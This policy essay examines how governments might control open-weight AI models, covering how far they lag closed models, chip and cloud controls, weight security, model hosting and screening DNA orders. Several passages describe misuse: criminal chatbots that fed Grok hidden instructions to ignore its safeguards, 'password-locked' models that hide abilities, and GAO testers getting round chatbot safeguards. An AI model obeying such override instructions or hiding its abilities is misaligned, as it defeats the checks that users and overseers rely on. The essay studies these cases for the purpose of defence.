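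Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes uses that a company selling access over the internet would probably not serve. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, under a licence that leaves the recordings with the communities that gave them. Farmers in East Africa diagnose disease in cassava leaves with a model small enough to run on a phone without a signal. A public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model and published everything, including the training data. Open weights also protect privacy by letting a hospital run a model on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone.

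These models are far from able to help with a biological weapon, and a sensible agency would leave them alone. The harder choices concern the largest open models, which put downward pressure on prices. In September 2026, by Mozilla's figures, the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on a widely used index and cost 60% as much to use. The technology analyst Ben Thompson (2026), in *谁在害怕中国模型？* ("Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?"), cautions that open weights are free to download but still take computing power for every answer. He attributes part of the price difference to a shortage of computing capacity that has pushed up American prices.

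Developers also have commercial reasons to publish. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Publishing the weights let other companies run the model on their own machines. This commercial incentive would work against a voluntary appeal for restraint.

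For an agency concerned with attacks, the most important benefit of open models may be that they help defenders. Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations check their own software, including old systems that security specialists rarely look at. Thompson argues that the Trump administration's limits on using American frontier models for security work left American companies to defend themselves with Chinese ones. A restriction that defenders obey and attackers avoid could make security worse, as the export rules on intrusion software nearly did in 2015.

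The US government has so far accepted most of this case. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but that the government should build its ability to monitor them. According to Mozilla, the government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

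### How far open models trail closed ones

The value of a restriction depends partly on how soon an open model with the same ability would appear anyway. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this delay in days. For each open model, it counts from the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high on a common index to the day the open model's weights became public.

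Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the frontier when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open model had appeared. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier flagship releases had similar lags, with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at 71 days, DeepSeek-R1 at 130 and Kimi K3 at 95. Since the lag grows by a day each day until the next open release, launch-day figures make it look shorter than it usually is. The research group Epoch AI, which averages over time, estimates that the lag has been four months since January 2026, compared with three in its earlier estimate.

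Mozilla gets a similar result, about 4.4 months, by comparing the length of the tasks that models can complete. It calculates that the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open ones.

The measured lag of open models depends heavily on the tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Developers may be training their models towards the public tests, deliberately or not. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind on Raschka's index, but the research firm SemiAnalysis, using its own combination of tests, credits it only with closing the gap to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model more than a year old by then. A range of three to ten months reflects this uncertainty better than any single figure, and the lag in hacking or biology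 may differ from the average.

All these figures measure the lag from the date a closed model goes on sale. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. An agency that saw their internal test results could therefore have more time to prepare than the published lag.

### The arithmetic of delay

A group that has to train its own model faces a longer wait. Suppose that a dangerous capability costs *C* to develop today, that the group can spend *B*, and that the cost of reaching the same capability falls by a factor of *k* each year. After *t* years the cost is *C*/*k*<sup>*t*</sup>. The group can afford it once this equals *B*, which gives

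*t* = ln(*C*/*B*) / ln(*k*)

With *C* at $100 million, *B* at $1 million and *k* at 3, the wait is about 4.2 years.

The hardest number to estimate is *k*. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, based on language models from 2012 to 2023. That makes *k* about 2.8. The margin of error on the halving time is 5 to 14 months, which puts *k* between about 1.8 and 5.3. Chips have also become cheaper. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing power each year, the central estimate of *k* rises to about 4. Progress since 2023 may have been faster.

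The table gives the wait in years for a capability that costs $100 million today.

| Yearly fall in cost (*k*) | Budget of $100,000 | Budget of $1 million | Budget of $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 (slow end of the estimate) | 11.8 | 7.8 | 3.9 |
| 2.8 (central estimate) | 6.7 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| 4 (central estimate with cheaper chips) | 5.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 5.3 (fast end of the estimate) | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.4 |

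The wait depends more on *k* than on the budget. At the central estimate of *k*, a group with ten times as much money waits only 2.2 years less, while moving from the slow end of the estimate to the fast end shortens the wait for a group with $1 million by five years. The formula assumes that money is the only obstacle, but a small group would also need skilled people and a supply of chips, so the wait is probably longer for most criminals.

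Once anyone publishes weights with the capability, no group has to wait any longer for it, whatever its budget. At the present average lag, publication would come after about four months, whereas the group with $1 million would otherwise wait 4.5 years. Theft of the weights would have the same effect for whoever received them.

An agency should therefore be careful about claiming that a national restriction gains time. In December 2026 the best American open model was about three months behind the best Chinese one. If the United States had forbidden its own companies to publish, attackers could still have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro without giving up any general ability. To gain time, a restriction has to cover whichever developer would otherwise publish first.

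The same formula suggests why open models follow so closely. With *k* at 2.8, a four-month lag means *C*/*B* is about 1.4, so developers of open models would need roughly 70% of the leaders' budget to stay that close. If they spend less, something else is helping them. Thompson points to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. He argues that Chinese developers benefit from distilling American frontier models, while terms of service prevent American developers of open models from doing the same. If he is right, closed laboratories could lengthen the lag without a ban on publishing, by detecting customers who systematically copy their models.

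### What to do with the delay

Every delay in the table is temporary. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, bases her case against an AI nonproliferation regime on this fact. She accepts that advanced AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier and that some groups would try them. But she objects to the aim of keeping dangerous capabilities from such groups indefinitely, which she found in the plan by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang.

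Toner argues that a government can track the most advanced models by concentrating on the largest computing clusters, because the cost of training the best model keeps rising. But to stop amateurs from making smallpox, it has to control a fixed level of capability, and the cost of reaching that level keeps falling. She compares this to a world where the amount of uranium needed for a bomb shrank every year. Inspectors could begin with enrichment plants but would end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. A permanent AI regime would become more intrusive and less effective in the same way.

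Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide spread, when defenders know what is coming and can prepare. For cyberattacks, she suggests training the operators of power grids and other essential services, building new defensive tools with the best available models, and planning how to recover from a major attack. For biology, her examples include screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment and monitoring for outbreaks. She also supports lengthening the buffer through "limited, targeted nonproliferation efforts" and better forecasts of what models will soon be able to do.

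*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) observes that controls on which AI systems companies build, and on how those systems spread, become less practical as the number of developers grows, and that they block good uses along with bad ones. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that nuclear nonproliferation was enormously costly even though uranium provided a physical bottleneck to control.

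In November 2026 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan made a broader case in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think how quickly people and organisations change will determine when its effects arrive. They want governments to reform institutions and consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

The view that organisations change slowly is a good reason to start building resilience early, but it also counts against relying on resilience alone. Hospitals and electricity companies change slowly, while a criminal group can adopt a new model in an afternoon, without a budget round or a safety review.

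Toner described the gap between frontier models and open equivalents as "months or years". It is now about four months on average, and few of the preparations on her list would be finished in that time. She admits that this buffer may be too short, that defences may be too hard to put in place, and that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. She is not optimistic about our chances if AI advances fast enough to create several new threats at once.

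Her disagreement with supporters of an agency is therefore narrower than her title suggests. She reports that many people who call for nonproliferation, when pressed, want to delay open releases by a year or two to give defenders time, which is close to her own position. Her full objection would apply to an agency that sought a permanent monopoly on dangerous AI, but an agency that tried to extend the delay from four months to sixteen for a few capabilities would be carrying out part of her plan.

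### Harms for which defence is slow

Such a delay would help much more against some harms than others. Banks can respond to AI-written phishing within weeks, for example by adding a confirmation step to large payments, so delaying a model that writes better emails would achieve little. In other cases, the defence takes longer to put in place than the delay lasts.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test from October 2026 with GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model. Firefox's developers had published security fixes in the browser's source code but had not yet sent the update to users. GLM 5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks for six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Browser developers can respond by shipping updates sooner, since most copies update themselves. Owners of hospital scanners or power station control systems often can't update their machines that quickly.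 Such machines may run for ten years or more, and installing an update can mean shutting them down.

Defence is harder in biology. The fastest vaccine programme, against Covid-19, took about eleven months from publication of the virus's genetic sequence to the first authorisation of a fully tested vaccine. Nobody can begin that work for a virus that an attacker has yet to design, so the useful preparations are those that work against many viruses. A government can buy masks within a few months and can require DNA suppliers to screen their orders, but scientists have been working for decades on the universal flu vaccine that Toner mentions.

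Society can hardly prepare defences against some harms. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse images, and no preparation by society protects the children depicted. Delay would only postpone this harm, so it is better to permanently ban the purpose-built and converted systems, as Britain and the European Union have done.

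For each danger, an agency could compare how long defenders need with how long it is likely to be before an open model has the capability. If defenders need less time than that, the agency should leave publication alone and make sure they start. If they need somewhat more, a delay could prevent real damage, and the agency would know roughly how long a delay to ask for. If the defence would take decades, a one-year delay would only postpone the danger by a year, though a year without an engineered pandemic would be worth a great deal.

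Moonshot has already adopted a rough version of such a delay. It says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model*, 2026). According to Maier, the company justified releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro by saying that the model was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The rule is a useful start, especially from the company with the best open model. But it treats three months on a closed service as three months of exposure, even though the service's account checks and monitoring may have kept attackers from using the capability until Moonshot published it.

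Staged release would use the time better. Casper and colleagues suggest that developers first offer partial access to a model, watch for unexpected uses, and revise their safeguards or plans before publishing the weights. Özcan and colleagues would make each degree of openness depend on demonstrated safety. For most models, this would delay access for outside researchers and businesses by a few months at most. For a model that gives serious help with a pathogen or an attack on a power grid, staged release would let an agency postpone publication while defenders caught up, if it had found the capability in time.

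## Chips, cloud services, secured weights and hosting sites as points of control

Staged release depends on the developer's cooperation. An agency could also act on what attackers need from other people: chips, rented computing power, a copy of the weights, a site to download them from and, for a biological attack, DNA.

Chips, cloud services, secured weights and hosting sites are each a chokepoint to the extent that harmful users need it, few parties control it, and somebody can see how people use it. Attackers who can do without an input will avoid controls on it. If there are many suppliers, one of them will sell to attackers. Suppliers who can't see what their customers do can't tell whom to refuse.

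### Chips

In the United States, companies that want to export advanced AI chips to listed countries apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office. The application names the chips, the buyer and the intended use. After delivery, BIS can do an end-use check, sending officers to the buyer's premises to see whether the chips are there and being used as promised. Hendrycks and colleagues want licences to cover later transfers too, so that the authorities would know where every high-end chip is. They also want inspectors to confirm that chips written off as broken are out of use, because an owner could otherwise report a working chip as broken and sell it.

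Diversion usually begins with a sale that looks lawful. A company in a permitted country buys the chips, then ships them on or resells them to someone who does. The declared buyer may be a shell company or a real data centre that passes on part of its stock.

Location verification would make this harder. Each chip would hold a secret key for signing messages. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the reply takes 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 km away. If the server were in Singapore and the chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, the exchange would take at least 26 milliseconds. Slow networks can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. The method fails if someone extracts the key and puts it in another device,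 and it doesn't reveal who is using the chip over the internet.

Congress is considering a chip-tracking requirement in the Chip Security Act, which may become part of the annual defence bill. The industry's trade association called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but not in writing, that the company could comply, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

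The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips. The department can choose among several, including location signals and "periodic" audits. Rehman (2026) disclaims any legal expertise in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, but points out that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move incriminating equipment first. Nuclear inspectors make some visits at short notice for this reason.

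### The Megaspeed inquiry

Since November, Congress has been investigating whether Nvidia chips reached China through Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. The Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement with the Commerce Department that Commerce opened an investigation into possible export violations in 2024, and in May 2025 asked Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed. The next month Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and American and Singaporean officers carried out an end-use check there and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation.

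The allegation that Megaspeed diverted chips remains unproven. The joint statement announced no charges and did not specify how many chips were involved. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired outside lawyers for an internal inquiry, according to 黃 (2026), in *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* ("US Megaspeed case becomes a criminal investigation").

On 1 December two House committees questioned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, in private for 11 hours. In his prepared statement, quoted in Gioino's *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (2026), he said that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China "to the best of my knowledge". Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on one of the committees, said afterwards that Huang had admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China. On this point the Republican majority's summary, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways from Jensen Huang's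 Transcribed Interview* (2026), records only that Huang had seen reports of chip smuggling and did not deny them. Neither account reports him conceding that any of those chips went through Megaspeed. According to the summary, he also could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold the company or what checks it had made. The committees released the transcript on 4 December (ABC News, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's closed-door testimony released*, 2026).

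Lawmakers are also examining the government's conduct. Nvidia points out that it never received an "is informed" letter, the formal notice that sales to a particular customer need a licence. The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee has asked for a list of all such letters since January 2025. AsiaOne's *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026) reports that House Democrats want to know whether Nvidia influenced the Commerce investigation.

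Commerce had suspicions in 2024, but Nvidia did not block the customer until June 2025. Whatever the investigators find, that delay shows why an agency would need the power to suspend deliveries while it investigates, and a duty to tell the seller of its suspicions.

Prosecutors have made more progress in other cases. The Justice Department says the Trump administration has charged 17 people in six other or related investigations with smuggling chips worth billions of dollars. Those cases suggest that chip smuggling is common and risky.

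### Cloud services

A company that can't import chips may be able to rent them abroad. Until November 2026, a Chinese developer could rent restricted chips in a Malaysian data centre without breaking American export rules. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised in 2009 and 2014 that selling computing power over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

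A rule in force since 19 November narrows that gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to their foreign subsidiaries. The rule also applies if a data centre changes its customers later. It counts linked sites together, so operators cannot avoid it by splitting the work among them. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

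"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s.

The rule concerns Chinese companies. A more relevant control for criminals is customer identification, in which a cloud company checks who its customers are, as a bank does. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose checking everyone who buys computing power and recording each chip's owners from the factory onwards. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report any who train large models.

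A cloud company can see who pays, how many chips the customer uses and for how long. It usually can't see what the chips are being used for, and customers with sensitive data pay extra to make sure it can't. Identity checks would seldom reveal an attack beforehand, but they would give the police a name to start from afterward, unless the attacker used a stolen account.

### How many chips a copied model needs

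Chip and cloud controls have a much bigger effect on training than on the use of a finished model. Consider a model with one trillion weights. Developers often compress weights to 4 bits each, with a modest loss of quality, and a byte is 8 bits:

*1,000,000,000,000 weights × 4 bits ÷ 8 = 500,000,000,000 bytes, or 500 GB*

A server usually has eight chips. With 80 GB each, they hold 640 GB, which leaves 140 GB for the model's working memory. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, a group could rent that server for a week for about $4,000. Kimi K3.1 Pro, with about three trillion weights, would need 1,500 GB at the same compression, which fits on three such servers.

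The table compares this with other work on a trillion-weight model. For full fine-tuning, it uses the common assumption of 16 bytes of memory per weight, because the computer must also store the adjustments it is making. Lighter methods freeze the weights and train a small addition. For training from scratch, the table's figures are based on an assumed 10<sup>26</sup> operations, on chips that each perform 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> per second.

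| Task | 80 GB chips needed | Compared with the rule's threshold of about 760 |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model | 8 | 1% |
| Light fine-tuning | 8 to 16 | 1% to 2% |
| Full fine-tuning | 200 | 26% |
| Training from scratch in 100 days | 29,000 | 38 times as many |

The eight chips that can run this model would need nearly a thousand years to train it. An agency that watched clusters of several thousand chips could therefore notice most attempts to build a frontier model, though it would have to lower that threshold over time as the same capability takes fewer chips to reach. It would miss a group that runs or converts a copy of an existing model. Lowering the threshold to eight chips would mean watching many university departments, hospitals and start-ups, and the group could still buy a second-hand server.

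Chips limit the scale of misuse. One server is enough to generate phishing emails for a gang, but a criminal service with a hundred thousand customers needs many, as does an attacker who wants AI agents to probe thousands of networks at once. An operation of that size has large bills and regular suppliers that investigators can look for.

### Secured weights

Guarding a closed model's weights prevents them from being copied. The standard scale for weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, which defines five levels by the kind of attacker a developer could probably keep out.

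| Level | Thief | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | Days of work and up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | Weeks and up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A crime syndicate, a well-funded terrorist group or an insider | Ten people, months and up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's intelligence service, in a routine operation | A hundred people, a year and up to $10 million |
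| 5 | The most capable states, in a top-priority operation | A thousand people, years and up to $1 billion |

Level 3 matters most to an agency concerned with criminals and terrorists. To reach it, a developer keeps few copies of the weights, gives few people access to them, monitors those people and hires outsiders to try to steal the weights. Nevo and colleagues thought level 5 was not yet achievable and would take years of work with the government's help.

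Limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights also helps. At 1 MB per second, a 500 GB file takes almost six days to copy out, and a thief trying to stay hidden has to go even slower. A chatbot's answers are only text, so the limit need not affect its users.

Developers describe their security in different terms, which makes their statements hard to compare. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said the new standard should stop criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies, but it did not claim the same for sophisticated insiders or states that single the company out. That is close to RAND's level 3 but does not fully meet it, because level 3 also covers insiders. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework uses the RAND scale and recommends at least level 2 for a model that could seriously help with a mass-casualty weapon. The recommendation doesn't show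 what level the company has reached, and level 2 is too low for such a model because a capable crime syndicate could be expected to get past it. An agency could set one scale for all developers and send its own testers.

Hendrycks and colleagues also would not aim for level 5. They think security against a superpower is implausible and that pursuing it would do harm, because a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals, who would have to leave. They consider publication of dangerous weights worse than theft by a rival state, which has its own reasons to keep a stolen model secret.

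### Hosting sites

Most people who want an open-weight model get it from one of a few large websites. A site can delete a model, hide it from search or ask users to identify themselves before downloading it. New copies often appear quickly after a deletion.

In August 2024 the company Runway deleted its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image model, from Hugging Face. Other users soon uploaded copies to the same site. The following year Civitai, a site for image models, banned models made to imitate real people. 404 Media reported in July 2025 that users had moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

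Sites could do more to stop re-uploads. A file's hash, a short code calculated from its contents, lets a site recognise an identical copy automatically. But changing a single weight changes the hash, so an uploader can avoid detection in seconds. Comparing the weights would work better, because a lightly fine-tuned model stays numerically close to its original. Someone who understood the method could disguise the file, but most uploaders would probably not bother.

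Removal is therefore most useful against converted models whose users have only a casual interest, such as a teenager looking for a nudifier. Hosting sites could also hold a very capable new model for a few days of checks before anyone downloads it, though the developer could publish it elsewhere.

### DNA synthesis

For biological weapons, an agency can also control a physical input, because many laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order. Screening those orders works whether the buyer got advice from an open model, a closed model or no model.

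The screening of DNA orders has gaps. In an FBI-approved test reported in 2024, MIT researchers used simple disguises to order fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. AI protein design tools can also produce toxins whose sequences look unfamiliar but which may still work. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in 2025 that screening software missed many such redesigns. After its makers corrected it, the software caught about 97% of those most likely to work. Laboratories can also buy benchtop machines that make DNA, so no supplier checks the order.

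The law has left much of this to the companies. An American framework of 2024 made screening a condition only for buyers with federal research money. In May 2025 a presidential order told officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Britain's guidance of 2024 is voluntary. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act. A general duty to screen would be among the cheapest measures open to a government and would not require anyone to decide which AI models are dangerous.

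### The three-part plan in "Superintelligence Strategy"

The table scores each candidate on the three conditions.

| Candidate | Do harmful users need it? | Do few parties control it? | Can anyone see its use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for training a frontier model | Yes | Yes | Mostly, because the sites are large |
| Chips for running a copied model | Yes, but only a few | No | No |
| Cloud services | No; a group can own a server | Partly | The account and the volume, seldom the content |
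| Weights of a closed model | Only for what open models can't do | Yes | Yes, until someone steals them |
| Hosting sites | Only to get the first copy | Partly | Downloads, but not what follows |
| Made-to-order DNA | Yes, for many engineered pathogens | Partly | Yes; the supplier reads the sequence |

Hendrycks and colleagues build their nonproliferation plan on the first, second and fourth rows, and add controls on the use of closed models. Compute security would track chips, require periodic authorization for them to keep working, and let them connect only to approved chips. Information security would protect research secrets as well as weights. AI security would supplement a closed model's usual safeguards with compulsory government tests and with identity checks that give verified virologists more access than anonymous users.

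They do not expect any one measure to hold, and compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes rarely line up. But the layers don't fail independently, because a group that downloads a capable open-weight model gets past all of them at once. If the failures were independent, three layers that each stop 70% of attackers would let through only 2.7% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3).

Compute security is also aimed at both pariah states and terrorists, but it suits only the first. A pariah state might try to train a large model, and chip controls would hinder it, but terrorists would almost certainly use a model that someone else had trained.

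To deal with open weights, the plan proposes, in only two paragraphs, an international agreement not to publish models with the skill of an expert virologist. For biology, the rest of the plan depends on this agreement, which would have to bind Chinese developers, who now publish the strongest open models. Hendrycks and colleagues think China may see keeping such tools from terrorists as in its own interest, as the Soviet Union did with nuclear material. That is plausible for pathogens but much less so for hacking, because defenders use the same ability to find the flaws they need to fix. The plan proposes no equivalent limit on publishing models that can hack.

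### Costs to trade, privacy and research

The November rule shows how quickly chip controls spread to countries they are not aimed at. According to Morrison Foerster, it adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk of diversion. Qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. A Malaysian cloud company therefore has to wait for a licence to get chips that a qualifying American competitor in the same city can buy without one. Governments whose companies lose business this way have less reason to help with end-use checks and more reason to welcome another supplier's chips.

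Privacy suffers most if cloud companies have to inspect what customers run as well as who they are, because hospitals, law firms and journalists rent computers for confidential material. A location signal that gives only the country reveals little by comparison. But a chip that needs permission to keep working lets whoever grants that permission interrupt its owner's business, and an honest foreign buyer could reasonably refuse it.

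Guarding weights burdens the people who work near them. Hendrycks and colleagues would relax the legal limits on background checks and let the government circulate information about dismissed employees whom it considers serious security risks. That judgement could end a career, and they mention no way for the employee to contest it.

The effect on research depends largely on how quickly researchers can get exceptions. A vaccine laboratory has good reasons to order pathogen DNA and to ask a model questions that its filters would block for an unverified user. Verified access can serve such a laboratory well if approval takes days, but if it takes months, researchers will turn to an open-weight model that requires no identification. The agency will then lose track of the people who were most willing to be checked.

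## Finding harmful models and measuring what they can do

A cloud company or hosting site can turn away a harmful model only if somebody has worked out which models are harmful. An agency would have to find such models and then measure their uplift, meaning how much more able a person is to cause harm with the model than without it. After an attack, investigators also want to trace who made the model and who used it, which they call attribution. The evidence for these tasks is scattered.

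| Task | Evidence it needs | Who holds that evidence now |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Criminal advertisements, uploaded files, customers' requests | Security firms, hosting sites, developers of closed models |
| Measuring uplift | Tests of the model, and knowledge of which steps real attackers fail at | Developers, testing institutes and security firms; intelligence services for the attackers |
| Attribution | Account and payment records, server logs, seized computers | Developers, hosting sites and cloud companies; police and intelligence services |

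The think tank CNAS (2025) found that technical expertise in advanced AI was still concentrated in a handful of companies, and that their commitments to share information with the US government were voluntary.

### What criminals are buying

Sellers on criminal forums have advertised their own AI since 2023, when a chatbot called WormGPT appeared. Researchers who examine these products usually find that they run on someone else's model. In June 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two newer chatbots that used the WormGPT name. One appeared to pass its customers' questions to Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, along with hidden instructions to ignore the safeguards. The other appeared to run on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. Google's threat researchers reported in February 2026 that Xanthorox, which its seller described as a private, custom-built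 AI, ran on several commercial products, including Google's Gemini.

Other sellers openly sell access to models. Microsoft sued a group that had collected leaked access keys from Microsoft customers and resold access to the company's AI service, with instructions for making forbidden images. Some criminals sell only what a model has produced. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a seller with little skill had used its model Claude to write ransomware, which he offered for $400 to $1,200.

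Threat reports describe selected cases, so they cannot show what share of the trade consists of new models. But most of the cases they describe involve resold or disguised access to existing models, which makes economic sense because a stolen key costs far less than training a model.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The users included suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals and commercial spyware vendors. In every case except one of illicit distillation, they used the company's less capable models. They may not have needed the strongest models, or the controls on those models may have stopped them. A search for new criminal models would have missed nearly all of this activity. Anthropic could see it because it took place on the company's own service.

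### Screening published models

Nobody keeps such logs for models that people run on their own computers, so an agency would have to look for the files. Some are easy to find, because uploaders often advertise that they have removed a model's refusals. Many people who use these models only want to write violent fiction or avoid silly refusals, so the agency would have to pick out the few models that are dangerous.

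An illustrative example, with invented numbers, shows why this is hard. Suppose that people have published 2,000,000 models, of which 200 are seriously harmful. An automatic screen catches 95% of the harmful models and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

*true alarms = 200 × 0.95 = 190*

*false alarms = 1,999,800 × 0.01 = 19,998*

*share of alarms that are right = 190 ÷ 20,188 = 0.94%*

More than 99 in 100 of the screen's alarms are false, even though it is accurate by ordinary standards. Harmless models so outnumber harmful ones that wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces far more alarms than the harmful models do. For half the alarms to be correct, the screen could wrongly flag only about one harmless model in 10,500.

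How much the false alarms matter depends on what happens to the flagged files. If a specialist spends half an hour on each, reviewing them all would take about 10,000 hours, or a year's work for six people, which a government could afford. If the hosting site instead deletes every flagged file automatically, it removes almost 20,000 lawful models along with 190 harmful ones.

A second test on the flagged models would help. If it caught 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, it would leave 171 true alarms and about 200 false ones. That assumes the two tests' errors are unrelated, which is optimistic, because both could wrongly flag a model tuned for crime fiction.

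Makers can also hide a model's abilities. In 2024 researchers trained "password-locked" models, which show an ability only when the request contains a secret phrase. An ordinary test would miss that ability. The researchers could usually recover it by fine-tuning the model on a few good examples, so a careful agency would fine-tune suspicious models before clearing them. The agency would still not see models that makers share only in private.

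### Uplift trials

The most direct way to measure uplift is a randomised trial. Researchers give one group of volunteers internet access and another group internet access plus a model, set both the same task, and compare the results. For dangerous subjects, the task is a harmless stand-in or one part of a plan.

In Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4, small groups wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Experts graded the plans, and the average was 25% for people with only the internet and 63% for people who also had the model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested practical work. Over eight weeks, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it.

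Because so few attempts succeeded in either group, the laboratory trial could have detected only a very large effect on the whole sequence. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks, though chance could explain the differences. Together, the trials suggest that the models of 2025 helped people much more with plans than with laboratory work. Bajema and Zarka's *Revolution or Evolution?* (2025), which drew on a survey and workshop with weapons specialists, similarly concluded that AI was changing the spread of weapons of mass destruction gradually and that many physical obstacles remained. It also warned that there were few historical cases to learn from.

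All this evidence predates the current models. The laboratory trial ran in the summer of 2025, and its results came out in February 2026. Open-weight models usually lag by about four months, so they could have caught up with the models in the trial before the results came out. To test models sooner, an agency would need to have volunteers, laboratories and ethical approval ready before a model arrived.

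### Expert red-teaming and the GAO's covert tests

Red-teaming is faster. Specialists act as attackers and try to get dangerous help from a model, including by evading its safeguards. This shows what a skilled person can get from the model, but without a comparison group it doesn't show how much the model added to what that person could already do.

In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, red-teamed the four most-used chatbots, Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, without telling the companies that make them. It randomly assigned each chatbot to one of two scenarios, a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid. According to GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), all four produced feasible plans in less than 12 hours. Safeguards reacted in every test by refusing, removing information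 or suspending the account, but the testers got round them every time with common techniques. The testers then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

The test is good evidence that the safeguards could fail against a persistent user. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that the testers ran the experiment only once on each chatbot, so the results are poor evidence about which was safest. The test also did not show whether the same people could have written equally good plans with a search engine. The companies told GAO that they had since improved their models and safeguards.

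### Simulated networks and the UK test

Testers can measure a model's hacking ability by letting it attempt a whole attack. They build a cyber range, which is a simulated network of computers, then give the model a goal and let it find a way in. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, has built several. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step range that imitates a small, weakly defended company. In AISI's tests, it finished the range in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt.

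AISI then built Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Testers had planted a weak route in earlier ranges for the model to find, but they planted none in this one. It took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

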